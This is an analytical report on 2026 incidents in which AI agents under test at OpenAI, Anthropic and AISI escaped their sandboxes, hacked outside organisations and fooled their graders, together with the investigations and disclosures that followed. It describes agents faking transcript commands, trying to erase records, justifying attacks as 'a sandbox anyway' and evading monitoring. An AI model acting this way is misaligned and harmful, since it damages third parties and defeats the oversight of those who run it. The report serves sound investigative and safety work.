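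Training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a local copy of a social media site, but the site had no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser had excessive privileges, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time directly. The grader rewarded the result. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

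Cheating in general also increased, although most of it was finding answers on public websites or in a program's version history. Labs can't simply penalise every shortcut, because they often want an agent to find efficient ones.

The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level during training, but serious cases, such as sharing data with agents that were not meant to have it, rose sharply. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it thinks they generalised from this to communicating through improvised channels.

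These trends fit the July behaviour well, but they can't establish what caused it, because many things change at once during training. OpenAI also describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and distracting messages from other agents. That combination looks less rare given that, by the end of May, agents in training had met impossible tasks, left one another notes and reached the internet, all without ExploitGym.

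### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. But the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked.

Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, during the hour when recruitment peaked. About 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer or get its source code, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or transcripts of other agents' attempts. Most had more than one motive, with 97 showing interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or transcripts. The exact shares are unreliable because the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully and a transcript could serve either purpose.

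Even so, their account better explains the attack itself. By 11 July, the agents could calculate any flag, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. They still needed a way to get the scorer to accept the flag as earned. OpenAI's account fits the preceding days better. On 8 July, agents were asking one another for public material about the evaluations. The search for Hugging Face credentials began the next day, after the agent that had started the board noticed a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a different hacking test.

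Some agents had no clear plan. The first to run its own commands on a Hugging Face server hoped to find earlier agents' logs, and reasoned that it had a large budget and could "help broader ecosystem". The classifier found a wish to help other agents in 21 of the 100 cases.

The agents' motive affects which precautions would work. Keeping solutions off the internet would stop an agent looking for answers, but not one trying to learn about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer didn't read transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. If they had known this, they might never have attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI would have received false scores.

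### How Anthropic tested its models' explanations

OpenAI's agents wrote openly about cheating. Anthropic had a harder problem, because two of its models had written that the systems they were attacking were simulated, and the company needed to find out whether that belief explained their behaviour.

Researchers began by rereading the models' reasoning, although a model may not write down everything that influences it. The researchers also cut transcripts off at chosen points and asked the model questions, such as whether it was affecting real systems, but the answers varied with how the questions were worded.

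Resampling relies less on what a model reports about itself. Researchers restarted the model many times from one point in a transcript, often after changing the evidence it saw, and compared how often it went ahead with the action. The weakness is that the transcript still contains everything the model had already done, which may encourage it to carry on.

Finally, the researchers used interpretability tools to examine the models' internal activity. One tool describes that activity in words, and another measures how closely it resembles the activity that normally precedes a given word. The descriptions can be made up, so the researchers gave more weight to cases where the two tools' results matched.

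Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw its tool results without the earlier reasoning judged 79% of those results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs only three times, in about 1% of its actions. This gap was the clearest sign of bias. The gap was smaller for the internal research model, where a fresh copy classed 66% of the evidence as real, compared with 31% during the original run.

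Soon after Mythos 5 decided to publish the malicious package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers, but by the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero. It acknowledged possible harm about twice as often when researchers described its answer as a private note that the operators would not read (27%, compared with 13%).

The table shows what happened when researchers reran parts of the three main incidents.

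| Model | What researchers changed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | Added strong signs that the systems were real | Said the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from 11%; acted outside the sandbox about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | Stated outright that the target was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route; looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns |
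| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of the task's scope immediately before its next step | Stopped in 90% of reruns |
| Mythos 5 | Placed the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of reruns |
| Internal research model, where it had originally stopped | Nothing | Stopped in 5.5% of reruns |
| Internal research model, after losing its target | Allowed it to end a broken task without penalty | Ended the task in every rerun |
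| Opus 4.7, on finding the real company | Added a record showing that the company's website was years old | Acted against the site in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the site forbidding access | Acted against the site in 23% of reruns, almost always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a message from the operator forbidding access | Never acted against the site |

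The first result for Mythos 5 is the strongest evidence against the explanation that it simply made a mistake. If it had attacked because it believed the target was simulated, strong evidence that the target was real should have made it attack less often. Instead, it attacked at about the same rate while stating that the target might be real. It was not indifferent to whether the target was real, because being told so outright had a large effect. But it went ahead unless it was nearly certain that the target was real, whereas a careful human tester would have held off until they were almost sure it was simulated.

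The model usually obeyed a scope reminder when the reminder was fresh, but did so less reliably after a few turns of its own work. This suggests that momentum also contributed to its behaviour. In a run lasting thousands of steps, repeated reminders may therefore protect better than a single statement of scope at the start.

The interpretability results were weaker. Mythos 5 referred to its surroundings as simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these its internal activity showed signs that the model was treating the surroundings as real. Anthropic considers this evidence suggestive but inconclusive.

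### Anthropic's revised view

In July, Anthropic had judged the failure to be mainly operational because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. It was also encouraged that its newest model, the internal research model, had stopped after recognising a real company.

By the end of August, Anthropic had blamed two alignment problems as well as its operational security, although it was still unsure what the models had known. In September, it settled on biased reasoning (reading evidence selectively to justify carrying on) and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

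The experiments weakened both of the July arguments. Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation poorly predicted what it would do. The research model's decision to stop looked largely like luck, since it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If every stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have needed about 120 more actions to reach a 50% chance of stopping. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

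Opus 4.7, by contrast, usually accepted that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack it. When researchers asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted permission and whether that permission covered a real company's live system, it always answered that its actions were not permitted. It could answer the question of permission correctly but almost never raised it without being asked.

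The operational failure still matters, and Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have occurred in a properly isolated environment. But a false claim about internet access is unlikely to explain Mythos 5's behaviour at AISI, because AISI had deliberately enabled that access, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes.

Some of the pressure on the models came from having no way to give up. In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It tried to abort the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented this. It tried seven more times during the run, and meanwhile broke into an outsider's system and read one person's private information. The research model was willing to quit in the reruns, which suggests that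 a working exit could have prevented its attack too. An exit would be easy to add to almost any test, although a lab measuring maximum ability would have to make sure that its models didn't quit tasks they could have solved.

### Recreating the incidents in simulation

Four incidents are too few to show how often a model would behave this way, so Anthropic built simulated versions of them. In one, the agent faced a capture-the-flag task it could solve only by going outside its stated scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

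This is a large improvement on Mythos 5, but Mythos 5 was an outlier, and the newer models did no better than two older ones. Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company, scored 22% in the same test, and Opus 4.6, the later released version of the early model, scored 21%.

They did improve clearly in a second set of tests, which covered ordinary software and data work that an agent could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the boundary, but Opus 5 tried in 15% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%, so the recklessness also occurred outside hacking exercises.

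The absolute rates are uncertain, and probably higher than in a fixed test, because an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every run of the hacking scenario with severe harm, the model had also written that at least part of the situation was fake. It was right, so nobody was actually harmed. But Mythos 5 had drawn the same conclusion on the real internet, so a correct guess in a test is only limited reassurance that the next guess will be correct.

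A third simulation recreated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, including notes from other agents. None of Anthropic's production models, including Mythos 5, carried out the attack. The only model that did was one Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat.

### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic made that model by training Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 flawed environments. These were real training tasks that models had cheated on, or that reviewers had found to be open to cheating. After this training, the model attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs. In other simulations, it tampered with its own reward, gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. The Anthropic researchers also ran the cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training, and it misbehaved less.

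This experiment is stronger evidence about cause than OpenAI's training trends, because the researchers changed the training themselves and could compare the result with the earlier model. It shows that rewarding cheating can make a model willing to attack outsiders, but not that this happened in the real incidents. Production training includes many sound tasks, which may dilute the effect of flawed ones, and in the experiment another AI model simulated all the results that the agents received.

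Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Mild forms appeared in about 2–4% of its training episodes, usually when the model recognised a rule and then argued its way around it. They did not become more common as training went on, so Anthropic doubts that training consistently rewarded them.

Rarer episodes resembled the incident more closely. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless, dishonest or destructive actions by reasoning that it was in a simulation. In one, it decided to buy a ticket with a colleague's credit card because it was in "a sandbox anyway". Many training tasks take place in simulations, so models may learn to assume they are in one when unsure.

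Anthropic probably made matters worse by releasing a version of Mythos 5 trained without tasks meant to teach appropriate boundaries. In such a task, an obstacle makes success impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around it. Anthropic had trained one version with these tasks, but worried that they were making the model lazy and trained another without them. The second version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable.

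Anthropic now considers removing those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers resumed Mythos 5's training from a midway checkpoint with a broader set of boundary tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released version. Anthropic had weak evidence about the tasks' benefits at the time, so the decision was less careless than it looks in hindsight. But it did have a warning from its alignment tests, and it gave more weight to usability.

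### Whether the agents did what they were asked

The day after OpenAI's first disclosure, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that two experts disagreed about whether the agent had "gone rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said it had not, because it had done what it was asked, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the term fitted because the behaviour had gone far beyond what OpenAI intended. He said hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

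Later evidence supports Hobbhahn's view of OpenAI's case. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had been told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The task did not force the agents to join the attack. One recognised it as malicious and stayed out. Another vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access to a dataset, because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to get around security). But such restraint was rare. Of the roughly 1,300 transcripts examined, only three to six showed an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of those agents did.

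Woodward's view is more persuasive for Anthropic's incidents, in which the prompts ordered an attack and set no limits on where to look for the flag. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, has objected that people lumped the summer's cases together even though they involved different failures, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. He thought all of them lacked monitoring.

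Woodward is also right that an agent can misbehave without rebelling. It can do so while pursuing an assigned goal, just as an employee can commit fraud to meet a sales target. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercises. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass their test, and OpenAI still calls the July behaviour misaligned. Clearer instructions would probably have stopped Opus 4.7, which never attacked the real company in reruns where the operator forbade it. They would have helped less at OpenAI, where many agents already understood the rules and broke them.

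## Letting outside investigators in

OpenAI and the outside investigators disagreed about why agents had attacked Hugging Face, even though the investigators' transcripts came from OpenAI. A lab that investigates itself holds nearly all the evidence, decides how much to publish and has a commercial and legal interest in the conclusion. An outsider can check the lab's account and add what it left out. OpenAI's 37-page report on the July attack came out on the same day as the outsiders' 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Willison found that OpenAI's report mostly repeated what the company had told a security conference three weeks earlier. The biggest revelation, the number of agents involved, came from the outsiders' report.

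Not every outside investigator is free to publish its findings. After a security breach, companies commonly hire security consultants through their lawyers. The company can then argue that legal privilege, which keeps communications with a lawyer confidential, covers the consultants' findings, although courts don't always agree. These consultants may be very good at tracing an intruder, and staff may talk to them more openly because the findings are confidential. But they work for the company, which normally decides whether anyone else reads the findings. An independent reviewer publishes conclusions under its own name, but their value depends on what the lab lets the reviewer ask, read and publish.

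### A warning in May

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was studying the labs' agents before the attack on Hugging Face. In May 2026 it published its first Frontier Risk Report, on the danger that agents inside an AI company might deliberately cause harm. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their chains of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved the non-public evidence it could publish, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement.

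METR concluded that agents inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. The May report also documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. These included sandbox escapes, faked results and attempts to cover up what the agents had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

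Events over the summer confirmed METR's view of what agents could do, as OpenAI's agents kept a joint project going for days before staff understood what was happening. But this doesn't quite fit the definition of a rogue deployment, because OpenAI's staff had launched the runs and knew they were running. The agents were also trying to pass a test, which is a more ordinary goal than the term suggests.

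OpenAI had taken part in METR's study, but in late June its on-call staff advised against stopping a run whose agents had got around their isolation. OpenAI's leaders could learn from a report on four companies that such behaviour was possible, but an engineer could hardly use it to decide what to do about a particular alert.

### What METR asked for and what OpenAI agreed to

On 28 July, METR published a proposal for labs to log incidents like this one systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. The next day, METR and Redwood Research reached an agreement with OpenAI that covered much less. The table compares the proposal, as The Decoder describes it, with the review that Wijk and colleagues carried out.

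| METR's proposal | The OpenAI review |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts by the end, with small parts missing from most |
| Interview staff | Spoke with nine researchers in some depth |
| Search training data for the origins of the behaviour | Out of scope |
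| Ask whether the agents would have done something worse | Out of scope |
| Judge whether the planned fixes would work | Out of scope |
| Take weeks or months | Six days on site |

METR had acknowledged that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner, and this one did so within seven weeks of the attack. But the investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident, the extent of the damage or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and these include some of the questions on which a lab's own answer is hardest to trust.

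The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. The investigators saw only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt its package store. They had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they had missed no critical steps between late June and the rebuild.

OpenAI also added a question of its own about whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to the agents' behaviour, and the answer was yes. The question was worth asking, but it was also convenient for OpenAI, because the answer moves some of the blame from its models to a test that other people wrote.

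### Six days at OpenAI

The team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. METR's edition of the report by Wijk and colleagues describes Greenblatt as contracting with METR, so the inquiry was closer to the work of one organisation than of two.

The investigators had planned a single two-day visit. During that visit, at the end of July, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts, and about 200 more when they asked for broader evidence. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the investigators could not tell how much of the attack the transcripts covered. Their first draft warned that they could draw no confident conclusions.

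On a second visit, in early August, they found a way to check. They picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found the writers of only three of the 15. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

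OpenAI had earlier decided against assembling a fuller set of transcripts because it would take too long. After this result, it ran a simple search for agents that had used the board, provided the resulting 1,196 transcripts, and invited the investigators back for two more days. They traced another 100 random messages and apparently identified the agent behind 99 of them. If missing agents had written 5% of all messages, the investigators would have traced that many only about 4% of the time, so the new set probably included nearly every agent that posted. It would not include agents that joined the attack without using the board.

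The investigators learned only on their last visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. If OpenAI had held the investigators to the original two days, their report would have covered less than half of the attack, and they would not have known that some of their evidence was false. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but it had no obligation to do so.

The outside investigators never got to run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, so they could not do experiments like Anthropic's reruns. They could describe the agents' stated reasons in detail but had no good way to test those reasons.

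### A suspect as research assistant

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). This was far more than three people could read, so the investigators had agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. In each of 12 sweeps, the model went through every transcript looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive humans. It picked out relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, then wrote up what they found. The investigators checked as much of this as they could, but the write-ups alone came to well over a thousand pages.

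The estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack comes from one of these sweeps, so it depends on what the model counted as joining.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators never caught the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

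They made a reasonable choice, because they could not have covered so much material in six days without AI. Another developer's model would have been a useful check, but OpenAI would have had to show its confidential transcripts to a competitor's system. It would have been easier for people to read a random sample of passages unaided and compare their conclusions with the model's.

### When the transcripts are false

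Agents falsified about 7% of the transcripts, having learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. Their reasoning was consistently about fooling the automated scorer, and the investigators found no sign that the agents were trying to mislead human readers.

The known falsifications affected only a few entries in each transcript, so the 7% figure does not mean that 7% of the evidence is false. But the true share of transcripts with falsifications is probably higher than 7%. The sweep that produced the figure missed at least one case that the investigators had found by other means, and an earlier sweep for deception had missed all the falsifications.

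Larger falsifications are harder to rule out, since the most successful ones would be the least visible. The investigators thought them unlikely for two reasons. First, an agent had to take visible steps to set up the trick, and it could not see output left out of the transcript. Second, if larger falsifications had occurred, the investigators would have expected to find some cases between an obvious test and a perfect deception, and they found none. The first reason seems stronger because it depends on how the trick worked, not on how well the sweeps performed.

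The investigators also could not be sure that their other main source, the message board, was unaltered. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, one day after agents had gained administrator access to the computers it ran on. With that access, the agents could have changed or deleted old messages. The investigators thought this unlikely because they had seen agents try to delete messages and fail, but they had no transcripts from 19 July to check.

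Records from a different organisation are a better safeguard. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reported that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions in its own investigation. Agents had broken into Hugging Face as well, but falsifying both companies' records so that they matched would have been much harder. A longer inquiry could compare the two sets of records action by action. Wijk and colleagues took some technical details from the companies' timelines and concentrated on the agents' behaviour.

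In a personal essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the July attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That could happen if, for example, later agents manage to erase the record of what they did, as these agents failed to do. In October, METR argued that labs should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence.

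### Broader terms at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR considerably more freedom to investigate its four incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents to investigate whether the incidents were part of a wider pattern, which the OpenAI review excluded. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR.

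Anthropic discovered its January incident while collecting transcripts for METR, before the inquiry began. Preparing evidence for outside investigators can lead a lab to examine records it had overlooked. Anthropic also published the transcript in which Mythos 5 uploads its malicious package, so researchers it did not invite can check the company's interpretation of at least that incident.

AISI also intends to have METR review its incident, but was still working out the scope when it announced the plan. Unlike in the other cases, no single organisation controlled all the evidence. AISI ran the test and held the transcripts, while Anthropic had trained the model that produced most of the behaviour. Each has some reason to emphasise the other's part in what went wrong, so a useful review would have to cover AISI's decisions about internet access and monitoring as well as the model's behaviour.

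METR's list of updates, which runs to 5 November, includes no results from either inquiry. This is weak evidence that none had appeared, because the list also omits the August report on OpenAI. It does include an October project in which one METR employee and one from Redwood spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found new vulnerabilities, as a METR employee had at Anthropic in March. The October work tested OpenAI's safeguards directly, which partly fills a gap in the August review, but it doesn't explain why staff let the agents continue in June.

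### The price of an invitation

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the August report, apart from the general terms of the engagement. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotes in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. They say they disclosed any other removals that were important to their conclusions, but readers can't verify this.

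Labs have legitimate reasons to limit what outsiders see and publish. Investigators who hold several companies' secrets are an attractive target for hackers. METR disclosed in August that it had had two security incidents earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Money was a smaller problem. METR took no fee from OpenAI, although its team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. METR could afford to work without a fee because it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to mid-August.

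METR can't do this work without access, which the labs control. The investigators acknowledge that METR relies on good relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders again. These concerns affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. Their disclosure was honest, but it also shows that a lab can influence a report even if it removes nothing from the text.

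A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted neutral investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, said that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and bring in specialists such as METR.

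The critics are right that OpenAI chose the questions, and this is the review's most serious limitation. The answers still had value, because the investigators contradicted OpenAI's account of the agents' motive and their random sample showed how little of the attack OpenAI's first selection covered. But they could not follow the evidence into OpenAI's training methods or its decisions in June.

An investigator with legal powers could compel a lab to answer, but staff advised by lawyers might be less candid. METR's team benefited from researchers who volunteered their time and spoke openly during a busy period. The federal body that Arnold and Llerena propose could keep some of that cooperation if it used its powers mainly when a lab refused to answer.

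## Telling the people affected and the public

A company whose passwords an agent has stolen needs to replace them at once and can't wait the weeks an outside inquiry takes. The organisation running the test has to decide whom to tell, in what order, and how much to disclose. It may have to inform the owners of the systems its agents touched, the makers of any software the agents exploited, partners and other testers who may have the same weakness, and the public.

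### Who needs to know first

Labs should normally tell affected parties before the public. Only those parties can replace stolen credentials, search their machines for anything an agent left behind and warn their customers. To do this they need details, such as which accounts the agent used and when. Anthropic gave PyPI technical indicators of the malicious package that Mythos 5 had published. Security staff can search their records for such indicators.

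Reaching the right person can be hard. Anthropic began trying to notify three organisations on 27 July and had reached only two when it published three days later. AISI worked with GitHub to notify the users its agents had dealt with. This was sensible because an agent had just approached some of these people under false identities, which gave them good reason to distrust a message from another stranger.

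Software makers need a private report with full technical detail. Under the usual practice, called coordinated disclosure, the maker gets time to prepare a fix before the flaw is published. OpenAI's agents had gained administrator control through a flaw in Artifactory, JFrog's package store, and OpenAI reported that flaw to JFrog on 6 July. It later reported the other flaws its agents had found, and helped JFrog reproduce them and check the patches, according to OpenAI's technical report. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI referred only to third-party software. It named Artifactory a week later. Some caution about publishing details is reasonable even after a patch exists, because organisations that host their own copies of the software have to install the patch themselves.

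A testing partner may need to know about an incident as urgently as the victims do. Anthropic identified the incidents on 24 July and notified Irregular after the weekend, on 27 July, the same day it notified the affected organisations. Anthropic had already stopped its own hacking tests, but Irregular also supplied exercises to OpenAI, Meta and Google, and a call on 24 July would have let Irregular check those exercises sooner.

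A lab can usually wait to tell the public until the affected parties have had a chance to act, but it should not wait until all of them have replied. If Anthropic had held its announcement until it reached the third organisation, one unanswered message could have delayed a warning useful to every other lab.

### How quickly each organisation disclosed

The table counts from the day each organisation identified the incident. For Hugging Face, that is the day it shut the agents out.

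| Case | Identified | Affected parties told | Public told | Delay before telling the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, as the victim | By 13 July | Users advised on 16 July | 16 July | About 3 days |
| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July; others later | 21 July | 1 day |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July | 6 days |
| AISI | 28 July | GitHub before publication | 4 August | 7 days |
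| Anthropic, January incident | August | By 9 September | 9 September | At most 39 days |

Hugging Face disclosed the incident first, without knowing who had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous system of AI agents and advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. The company had already closed the flaws the attackers used to get in. It said it did not know which model was responsible, and suggested either a commercial model whose restrictions someone had bypassed or a freely available model with no restrictions. Both suggestions were wrong, but the advice to users was sound whoever the attacker was.

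Not knowing the source of the attack made Hugging Face's investigation harder. The company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It instead used GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines. Once OpenAI had identified the source, it gave Hugging Face access to its models through a programme for trusted security teams and contributed to Hugging Face's report on the attack.

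The delays in the table are short, but they don't measure how long the victims were unaware. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked may have waited up to 117 days to find out, since Anthropic says the earliest of the incidents it reported in July happened in April. Those affected by the January incident waited at least six months.

### Which day to count from

OpenAI's one-day delay is the shortest in the table only because it is counted from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in. The delay was 15 days counting from OpenAI's report to JFrog on 6 July, 24 days from the alert on 27 June, and about 56 days from late May, when an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission.

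The date of the report to JFrog is the hardest of these to dismiss. By 6 July, OpenAI knew that someone or something had taken over an internal server through an unknown flaw, and it had revoked the agents' credentials. It told JFrog about the flaw but did not tell the public how the flaw was discovered. OpenAI staff first described the earlier agent activity publicly on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference.

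OpenAI had some good reasons to say little in early July. It knew of no harm to outsiders, and publishing details of an unpatched flaw would have helped attackers. But it could have announced, without naming the product, that agents under test had got around their isolation and misused an internal service. That would probably have been useful, because Anthropic began searching its own transcripts two days after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. With a warning in early July, Anthropic might have found its three incidents and told the victims about two weeks earlier.

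However, a warning does not guarantee that others will act. AISI's agents began attacking an open-source project from the open internet on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report begin only once a company knows about an incident. Such a rule can reward a lab for not looking for incidents. It also leaves unclear whose knowledge counts. At OpenAI, for example, an engineer, an on-call team and the company's leaders learned different things at different times.

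It would be better to have separate starting points for the time limits on telling affected parties and telling the public. The time limit for telling an affected party should start when anyone at the lab has good reason to think an agent touched that party's systems, even if nobody yet knows how serious the effects are. The time limit for telling the public should start when the lab confirms that agents have got past their containment, whether or not they reached an outsider. Under this rule, OpenAI's time limit for telling the public would have started on 27 June, when responders traced how the agents had used the package store to get further into the network.

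Labs should also publish the dates of the first unsanctioned action and the first warning, so that others can make this calculation themselves. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the timeline in its August report, which the calculations above rely on.

### Speed against accuracy

Anthropic attributed its overconfident July claims about what its models believed partly to its wish to disclose quickly, which had limited its early analysis.

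Haste is only part of the explanation. AISI published seven days after discovering its incident and Anthropic six days after discovering its own, and both faced the same question about the same model. AISI wrote that it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, and that the evidence so far was mixed. Anthropic could have written much the same on 30 July without delaying publication.

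OpenAI made a similar mistake on 21 July, when it said all the evidence suggested the models were intent on finding a solution to their test. Wijk and colleagues contradicted that account five weeks later.

In both cases, the early account was much more reliable about dates and routes than about motives. The victims didn't need to know the motive to secure their systems. A first notice can therefore give the facts people need in order to act, and leave out the explanation until investigators have tested it. It should also describe the extent of the harm as provisional, since Anthropic's July account missed the records Opus 4.7 had deleted.

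Explanations may remain disputed for months. By late October, Anthropic and AISI had both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested in follow-up work on AISI's incident. But they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Readers benefit from seeing both views, and they would not have seen them if the two organisations had waited to agree on a joint account.

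Publishing in stages works best when readers can see what has changed. OpenAI added dated updates at the top of its original announcement, so anyone who opened it later would see them.

### What to publish and what to hold back

The organisations released very different amounts of information. AISI published a technical report alongside its announcement. In late July, Hugging Face released a 23-page report on the break-in, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post, as Fortune (2026) noted. OpenAI said it would publish more after an internal review. Its full report appeared on 26 August, 36 days after its first announcement.

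Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, observed that OpenAI's report contained no code and none of the real messages between agents that its staff had shown at Black Hat. Hugging Face's report included specific lines of code and evidence from its systems. Hugging Face could publish these more safely because it had already fixed the flaws in its own platform, and other companies could use the details to look for similar weaknesses. OpenAI had a better reason to omit working code, because its report concerned flaws in software that many organisations run themselves.

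It is harder to see why OpenAI left out the prompt it gave the agents. Publishing it would teach an attacker little, especially as ExploitGym comes with standard templates that labs can use or adapt, and would help readers judge how clearly OpenAI set the limits. Forlini suggested that OpenAI may not regard the wording of prompts as an important security measure. The company did not respond to her question about it. Wijk and colleagues provided some of this information by describing the agents' instructions.

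None of the labs identified every victim. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations its models had broken into, OpenAI called one storage service "Organization 1", and AISI's announcement did not name the open-source project. Naming a victim can attract further attacks, or embarrass a company that did nothing wrong. But customers of an unnamed company depend on that company to tell them whether an agent took their data. This matters most for the company from which Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk. The lab should at least tell such a company exactly whose records the agent took, so that the company can warn those people.

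Anthropic also cited the protection of victims when it withheld most of its transcripts. On 30 July it promised that within a week it would release a lightly redacted version of the transcript in which Mythos 5 built its malicious package. It published that transcript with its September assessment, nearly five weeks late if this was the first release.

The release still shows that a lab can protect a victim's identity without keeping the whole record secret. A lab could handle other transcripts the same way, or let an investigator read them privately when removing names would not hide who the victim is.

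### Complaints about late and partial disclosure

The US congressman Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic on 2 September that its answers to an earlier letter were "insufficient". He objected that the company had not released its logs or said how often its internal models had acted outside their containers in the past year, or whether it had told anyone. He argued that as long as Anthropic kept the logs to itself, nobody outside the company could check its assurance that production safeguards would have prevented the incidents.

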